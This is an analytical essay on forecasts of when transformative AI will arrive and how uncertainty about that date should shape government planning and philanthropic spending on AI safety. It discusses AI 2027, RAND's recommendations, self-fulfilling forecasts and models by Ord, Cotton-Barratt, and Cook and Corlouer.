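The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and the public learned a date earlier than the forecasters' medians, which were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group started writing, and they didn't rewrite the nearly finished draft when he changed his mind. They still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, and they wrote on their website that the scenario was not a confident prediction. A detailed scenario also tends to end earlier than its writer's median, because the writer can't include unforeseen delays.

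Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a forecast anyway. One commenter replying to Yudkowsky listed it among prominent predictions that would probably turn out much too early. Sarma and colleagues say Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, which seems to overstate his revision by a year.

Yudkowsky thought the title "AI 2027" would attract attention in 2025 but damage credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that his group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Kokotajlo himself had for a while preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another commenter doubted that the title would matter, arguing that nobody would hold it against the group if AI was plainly changing the world by the end of 2027, and that if it wasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

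That is probably right if the scenario is wrong by decades, but less convincing if it is two years early. A forecaster would consider that a good result, but officials who remembered only the title might have stopped listening just before they needed to.

### Preparing for several dates at once

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments not to plan around any single year. They want agencies to treat early TAI the way military planners treat a war over Taiwan. The planners prepare for that war without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how a date would change under different policies, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether anything she does would alter that chance.

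They would match the timing of each policy to a different kind of evidence:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, before anyone sells it, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts are, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
- Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, but the programmes that would deliver it take years to set up, so governments have to build them beforehand.

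RAND's researchers also recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions about late dates if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They don't want these triggers to cause automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance.

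This caution is reasonable, but a trigger that leads only to another discussion is easy to ignore. Both examples would also be hard to observe. A project lasting several weeks takes at least 80 hours of work, well beyond what METR can measure reliably, and outsiders depend on the companies to tell them how much of their research has been automated by AI.

Another objection is that preparing for early dates can also do harm. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues accept this, and warn that the mere possibility of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of precaution. They therefore prefer measures useful on any timeline, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. But they admit that if the earliest credible forecasts are right, many of these preparations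 won't be ready in time.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The 2026 appeals to slow AI development came partly from people who expected very capable AI soon, including Amodei. An early date makes such an appeal more urgent. If TAI is two years away and the research needed to make it safe will take five, slowing development could give that research time to finish, which more funding can't do.

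The same date can lead someone else to speed up. A government that expects a rival to have TAI in two years may decide that even a month's delay is too much. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept the same forecast can reach different conclusions because they have different aims and attitudes to risk.

Either response would affect whether the forecast comes true. The standard example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. The semiconductor industry built its planning around it, and companies invested to keep up with the predicted pace because they expected their competitors to do so. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

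AI forecasters have worried about having this effect. One commenter replying to Yudkowsky remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. They took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and join in without believing that it was dangerous. The recollection is anonymous and nobody can check it. If it is accurate, outsiders would have seen a later date than some of the foundation's advisers privately believed, which supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint and part of the defence.

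A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of TAI by 2029 if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if governments slow development. If publishing "50%" would create a 30% chance of a slowdown, the true probability falls to 41%. Publishing 41% instead would cause less alarm, so the probability would rise. If the chance of a slowdown is proportional to the published number, the only published forecast that would match the resulting probability is about 42%. Hardly any forecaster has that much influence, but the example shows why it is more useful to publish the 50% and 20% estimates separately. Separate estimates are also easier to score fairly, since a forecaster whose warning worked would otherwise seem to have been wrong.

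### How close are forecasters to the companies?

A forecast that can attract investment is worth money to the companies it describes, so it matters who makes it. In 2016 Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends, as the technical advisers he had talked to most about AI. He acknowledged the risk of relying too heavily on their thinking. Amodei now runs Anthropic. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post says the foundation's advisers earned unusually high investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected.

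People with these ties have a reason to exaggerate, but they may also know more. MacAskill recalls that in 2017, close advisers to the foundation expected AGI within 10 to 20 years, which looks better today than most outsiders' forecasts at the time. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had less reason to flatter AI companies, but they underestimated spending on training runs far more than Cotra did.

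The tests that forecasters rely on have similar problems. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Epoch AI, which built the test, also supplies much of the data on computation that forecasters use. Meta's entry in a public ranking was a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model that differed substantially from the one it released.

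Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is hard to achieve in such a small field. They thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments on their report, and they drafted most of its text with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fully independent forecasters would also have less access to the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, because that evidence is inside the companies. RAND's researchers suggest that companies could share it with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium. METR's review of Anthropic was a step towards such sharing, despite the redactions.

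## How should uncertainty about the date affect spending on safety?

A funder doesn't have to pick a year for TAI before deciding what to pay for. She can estimate how much good a project would do if TAI came in 2030, in 2031 and so on, multiply each estimate by the probability of that year, and add up the results. People in the field call the good that a unit of safety work does, if TAI arrives at a given date, its *leverage*. The rule is:

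**value of a project = sum of [p(t) × L(t)] over the years t after the project pays off**

Here p(t) is the probability that TAI arrives in year t, and L(t) is the leverage of the work if it does. The rule assigns no value to work that pays off after TAI has arrived. This is a simplification, since some of that work might still help.

### How much better does a slow project have to be?

Toby Ord applied this reasoning to writing a book. He had come to think it was too late for another book about threats to humanity, because a book takes about five years to have an effect, including planning, writing, publication and a year or more for people to read it. But he gives TAI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If leverage is the same at every later date, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if TAI were certain to arrive after those five years. Losing one-fifth of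 the value rarely changes a decision, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it stays the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that TAI arrives first.

The loss can be much larger with an earlier forecast or a slower project. Suppose a funder at the end of 2026 is choosing between a project that produces results in two years and one that takes ten. The table uses two invented forecasts and assumes equal leverage at every date.

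| | Late forecast | Early forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2052 | 2032 |
| Chance of TAI by the end of 2028 | 4% | 15% |
| Chance of TAI by the end of 2036 | 15% | 65% |
| Value the two-year project keeps | 96% | 85% |
| Value the ten-year project keeps | 85% | 35% |
| How good the slow project must be, compared with the fast one | 1.13 times | 2.4 times |

Under the late forecast, the ten-year project is the better choice if it would otherwise do 13% more good than the alternative, but under the early forecast it would have to do 2.4 times as much good. Some slow projects will meet even this demanding standard.

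These numbers can change a great deal if leverage differs between early and late arrival, so a funder needs a view about leverage as well as dates. If safety work is worth three times as much when TAI arrives before 2037, the slow project must be 5.3 times better under the early forecast and 1.4 times better under the late one. If the work is instead worth twice as much when TAI arrives in 2037 or later, the figures fall to 1.7 and about 1.1.

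The value of very slow projects depends the most on the forecast. One advocate of research into raising human intelligence through genetics says funders have turned such work down because they think AGI is coming too soon. If the work takes 20 years, it keeps 60% of its value for someone who sees a 40% chance of AGI in that time, but only 10% for someone who sees a 90% chance.

### The case for waiting

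In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that most direct research on distant dangers should wait. His reason was that people see far-off problems poorly and so aim their work badly, which he called *nearsightedness*. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that it was the wrong kind, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

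Ord made exceptions for work that gains from an early start. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is worth more before people have spent years on it. Training pays off over the rest of a career. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't speed it up. He was least sure about this last point, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

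A reader replied that recruitment and research are hard to separate. A movement needs interesting work to attract people who want to do it, and people who tackle a concrete problem learn things that years of planning wouldn't teach them. Ord had accepted part of this, since he thought early research could help with fundraising and academic credibility.

He advised spending the next decade mainly on recruitment, training and finding the right direction, and then shifting towards direct research. He relied on a survey in which experts gave median dates of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI. That decade ended in 2024, so anyone following the plan would be doing more direct research by now even if forecasts hadn't changed. Forecasts have since moved earlier, so the shift should go faster.

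### The case for preparing for early dates

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to do more direct work even if early AI is unlikely. If AI comes early, only the people already working on its dangers can help, so each of them does a larger share of the total work than if it comes late, when many others will have had the chance to contribute.

That matters if extra work has diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a few orders of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one more researcher is ten times as useful in the smaller group. His first model compares work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI in the 50 years after that:

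**value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = (pₑ ÷ pₗ) × (nₑ ÷ nₗ) × (rₗ ÷ rₑ)**

The subscripts stand for early and late. In order, the ratios compare the probabilities of the two cases, how well people can aim the work today, and the total work each problem will receive before its deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on late AI, although they considered early AI less than a quarter as likely.

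His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If a field grows in proportion to its size, 1% more work today leads to 1% more at every later date, however far off the deadline is. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, work on late AI was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI.

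Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. The estimates were also very rough. In the first model, combining everyone's lowest figures gives 0.12, and combining their highest gives 153. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be giving too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early.

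Today's forecasts strengthen the case for work on early AI. With the other estimates unchanged, even the second model favours that work once more than a quarter of the total probability falls within the next 20 years, and a forecast with a median of 2052 now puts well over a quarter there. The other estimates have probably changed too, because the field has grown since 2015. The harder decision now is how to divide work within those 20 years, for instance between preparing for TAI in 2029 and preparing for it in 2040.

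Diminishing returns can justify putting most of today's safety work into preparing for early TAI, even if TAI will probably come late. Suppose people today can do ten units of work, TAI has a 20% chance of coming early, and returns are logarithmic. If TAI comes late, other people will add 20 more units before it arrives. The best plan is then to put six of today's ten units into the early case. If later workers will add 40 units, all ten should go there. This assumes that today's work doesn't affect how many people join later. If it does, some of today's work should go into recruiting them.

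### How quickly should a foundation spend its money?

A foundation also has to decide how much of its money to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of this decision. A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year she can spend it on safety research, spend it on influence over the people who build AI, or save it and earn a return. She wants to maximise:

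**sum over years t of [chance that AGI arrives in t × chance that it goes well, given the preparation by t × a discount of 2% a year]**

The discount allows for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. A little preparation hardly helps, each addition after that helps a lot, and eventually the gains shrink.

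Most of the other inputs are guesses. Doubling the yearly research budget speeds up research by only 23%, and doubling the budget for influence makes influence grow 15% faster. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows may fall behind. At that rate, a useful contact made in 2028 would have about 14% of its value left by 2036. Influence also gets more expensive as governments and companies compete for it. The funder's money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%.

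The model gives these average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date of 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(The figures for the hard case vary slightly within the essay.)

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, less than every figure in the table. Earlier work had recommended just over 1%. Funders lose much more by spending too slowly if the median date is early. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improves the funder's result by 39% in the medium case if the median is 2030, and by 12% if it is 2050. In the hard case with a median of 2050, the improvement is under 2%.

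If safety is hard, the funder should save if AGI is far away and spend now if it is close. With a distant date, she can save until she can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve. With a close one, she won't have time to use the money she saves.

Which columns apply today depends on how many years away the median is. The early 2030s are a little closer now than 2030 was in 2022, and 2052 is about as far off as 2050 was then. Moving from the later median to the earlier one therefore raises the recommended spending rate from 5–15% a year to 25–35%. With a return of 8.5%, spending 30% a year would use up half the money in about two and a half years, while spending 10% a year would take almost thirty years to do so.

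These rates are too precise to adopt directly. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook and Corlouer think its worst weakness is that it leaves out safety research that other people pay for. If companies and universities will do most of the work anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also keeps the returns to spending constant, although in 2022 grantmakers were short of good projects and of staff to assess them. A funder who suddenly spent ten times as much would probably have wasted a lot of it. The recommended rate drops when the money grows more slowly, though it stays above what funders were spending.

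### How much money is there?

The model's dollar amounts date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, had about $32 billion. They assumed that about 15% of this would go to AI risk, which they rounded down to at least $4 billion. Spending 3% of that each year would come to about $120 million a year. Open Philanthropy had given $243.5 million to reduce AI risk since 2015, and Cook and Corlouer guessed that this was two-thirds of what all such donors had spent on it.

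More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Without his fortune, the same 15% comes to about $2.3 billion. Thirty percent of that would have been roughly $700 million in the first year, several times what funders were spending. The collapse also shows that money a movement saves to spend in ten years can disappear before then.

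By January 2026 the situation looked different. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) says the AI safety community will probably be fairly rich from investments in AI companies if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. But it would probably be impossible to find useful projects for tens of billions of dollars that quickly, according to the note. If so, the main constraint is a shortage of people and organisations able to use the money.

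Safety philanthropy is still tiny beside the industry it is trying to influence. If yearly spending had grown tenfold from $120 million, it would be about 0.2% of the $600 billion or so that the industry is investing in 2026. (This leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety.)

### Broad timelines

In 2026, Ord argued that people should stop choosing between early and late dates and adopt "broad timelines", a distribution that gives serious weight to both. He thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for AI that matches top experts gave only a 28% chance to the current presidential term, with 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

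He warns officials against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to choose whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't. The other is to wait for the forecasts to agree, which may not happen until TAI has nearly arrived and only crude responses are left.

Ord's more unusual claim is that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting late dates. By 2035 the White House will have changed hands at least once more, and other companies may lead the field. China will have had 13 years of export controls in which to build its own chip industry, and unemployment caused by AI may have transformed the politics. Plans that depend on today's officials and companies would be of little use by then, but a new research field or organisation could be very useful because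 it would have had time to grow. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a phrase Ord didn't understand. The field now has hundreds of people, and governments compete for their advice.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of this but argued that most people should still focus on early dates. He thinks that fewer people are preparing for early TAI, that it is easier to tell which work will help because less will have changed by then, and that early TAI is more dangerous. He also expects people to think more clearly about a problem that is near. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argues that preparation for early TAI usually remains useful if TAI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

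If the last argument is right, it is a strong one, because a bet on early dates then loses little when it fails. Another reader doubted it, arguing that AI companies also say that AI is coming soon and that they must stay in the lead to make it safe, and that their efforts to stay ahead bring it closer. Someone else answered that Greenblatt's advice wasn't meant for employees of those companies, since those employees have no real power over how AI turns out.

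The claim that greater danger means greater leverage is less secure. If the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as more work is done, extra work achieves little when either success or failure is nearly certain. So a very early date supports Greenblatt's case only if the situation would be bad but still recoverable.

Forethought points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, a consideration both sides tend to leave out. Two researchers there estimated the value of that future for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated, on a scale where 1 means a future close to the best possible.

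| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both researchers gave the highest value to 2035. If automation comes in 2027, rapid progress makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. If it comes in 2045, an authoritarian China is more likely to be in the lead. On these figures, and ignoring how likely each date is, a project aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. But the two researchers' values differ by a factor of three to five, and they say they could easily have ranked a different date first on another day, so their distinction between the two parts of the problem is more useful than the numbers.

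Forethought advises different groups to focus on different arrival dates for transformative AI. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably concentrate on early dates, because few people like them would be available if it arrived soon. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, which would leave time to build organisations that can use their money. By then, they may also be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. People working on what happens after a takeover has been avoided, such as protecting democracy, should focus on dates around 2045.

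This resolves part of the dispute between Ord and Greenblatt. A researcher can follow Greenblatt while a foundation follows Ord, and the two would complement each other. Greenblatt himself has argued that funders spend too little on building a community of people who care about the long-term future, and much of that work is slow to produce results.

AI developers have less room to divide the labour this way, because a company must be ready whenever its own systems become dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of dates as plausible, including some before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place even if the date is early.

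### Paying for more time

So far the probabilities in the rule have been fixed, but spending might also change them. One person who replied to Ord argued that funders spend too much on making AI safe and too little on delaying it, especially if TAI is close.

A delay also raises the value of every slow project. Suppose the early forecast above gives a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2036. If every date in that forecast moves one year later, the ten-year project keeps 40% of its value instead of 35%.

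How people use the extra time matters more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable AI and safety research. It finds that extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to reduce risk, and nobody knows how productive that research is. Suppose TAI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and each year of delay lets researchers cut this by one percentage point, while wars, pandemics and misuse of existing AI add 0.3 points. A year's delay then lowers the total risk by 0.7 points. If the research is only a quarter as productive, it cuts the risk by 0.25 points, and a year's delay raises the total by 0.05 points.

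*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts another drawback of delay, the services that customers lose while they wait for a better system. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that most research is about predicting the arrival date, and much less is about which date would be safest.

A funder also has to ask whether her money can delay AGI at all. Cook and Corlouer left this out of their model because they thought funders had little power to do so, especially if AGI was close. That view was reasonable in 2022 but is less safe now that some AI companies have paused training and called for a slower pace. A foundation still can't make that decision for them, but it can fund work that makes an agreement easier to reach, such as developing ways to check whether companies are complying. This work takes time, so efforts to delay AGI may also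 need to start early.

### The case against urgency

Sceptics can accept that TAI might come soon and still object to rushing. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual argument for urgency, which is that if TAI doesn't arrive until 2050, people who prepared in the 2020s will have lost little, because they will still have trained experts and ways to test AI systems. They also describe the reply that money spent on speculative cases can't go to present problems, and that hasty rules could block defensive uses of existing AI or restrict open-source development.

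Being wrong in public can also be embarrassing, which is the worry about the title of *AI 2027*. Cotton-Barratt raised the same problem in 2015, but he thought embarrassment was more likely to push researchers away from early dates. If AI has only a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who prepares for it will almost certainly seem to have wasted years of work, even if preparing was the right decision.

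Some sceptics call the argument *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager, because it uses enormous stakes to justify acting on tiny probabilities. Greenblatt has answered that people vote, fight in wars and campaign for unlikely policies without anyone calling them Pascalian. The objection doesn't fit the forecasts, since a 10% chance of TAI within a few years isn't tiny. It applies better to one donor's chance of changing the outcome, as it does to one voter's chance of changing an election.

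One philosophical objection is that the stakes may be smaller than people sometimes claim. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of destruction in every century, forever. It can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a large gain but far short of the millions of years that people sometimes cite. The larger figures require the risk to fall sharply and stay low once humanity gets past TAI. That might happen if safe AI helped to prevent other disasters, but it is an extra assumption, and a high risk today does not support it. The objection does not weaken the ordinary case for safety work, because people alive today have plenty of reason to avoid a catastrophe.

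Together, these objections are strongest against expensive measures that make sense only if TAI is close, and much weaker against cheap preparations that would be useful even if it is far off.

### What changes between 2052 and the early 2030s?

Much of the debate about dates makes no difference to a funder, because she would make many of the same decisions with either median.

| Decision | Median of 2052 | Median in the early 2030s |
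|---|---|---|
| Share of capital to spend each year, on Cook and Corlouer's model | 5–15% | 25–35% |
| A ten-year project instead of a two-year one | If it is at least 13% better | If it is at least 2.4 times better |
| Recruiting school students, or backing candidates for junior political office | Often worthwhile | Only if unusually promising |
| Safety research on today's kind of AI | May be out of date when it matters | Likely to apply |
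| Helping to build an AI safety field in China | High priority | Lower priority |
| Government staff who can test AI systems | Worth funding now | Worth funding now |
| Plans for TAI arriving within five years | Worth having | Essential |

Several of these examples come from Forethought. A student recruited at 17 probably can't do much by 2028 but could be an experienced researcher by 2040. China's attitude to AI safety matters more if TAI comes later, because a Chinese company is then more likely to be in the lead. Forethought also thinks shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment for a safety funder if TAI comes early, because over a longer period other companies may overtake them or the market may crash.

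The last two rows barely change. Staff who can test AI systems are useful whenever TAI arrives, and plans for very early TAI are worth having even with the later median, because Cotra forecast a 10% chance of TAI by 2031. Sarma and colleagues say that tracking what AI can do and holding regular international talks are also useful whenever TAI arrives, but that some other policies depend on the date. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if TAI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects workers makes sense mainly if it isn't.

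A funder who can't decide between the two forecasts should average them before applying the rule. If she gives them equal weight, the two-year project keeps about 90% of its value and the ten-year project keeps 60%, so the ten-year project has to be 1.5 times as good. Averaging the two thresholds in the table instead would give nearly 1.8, so she would turn down some slow projects that are worth funding.
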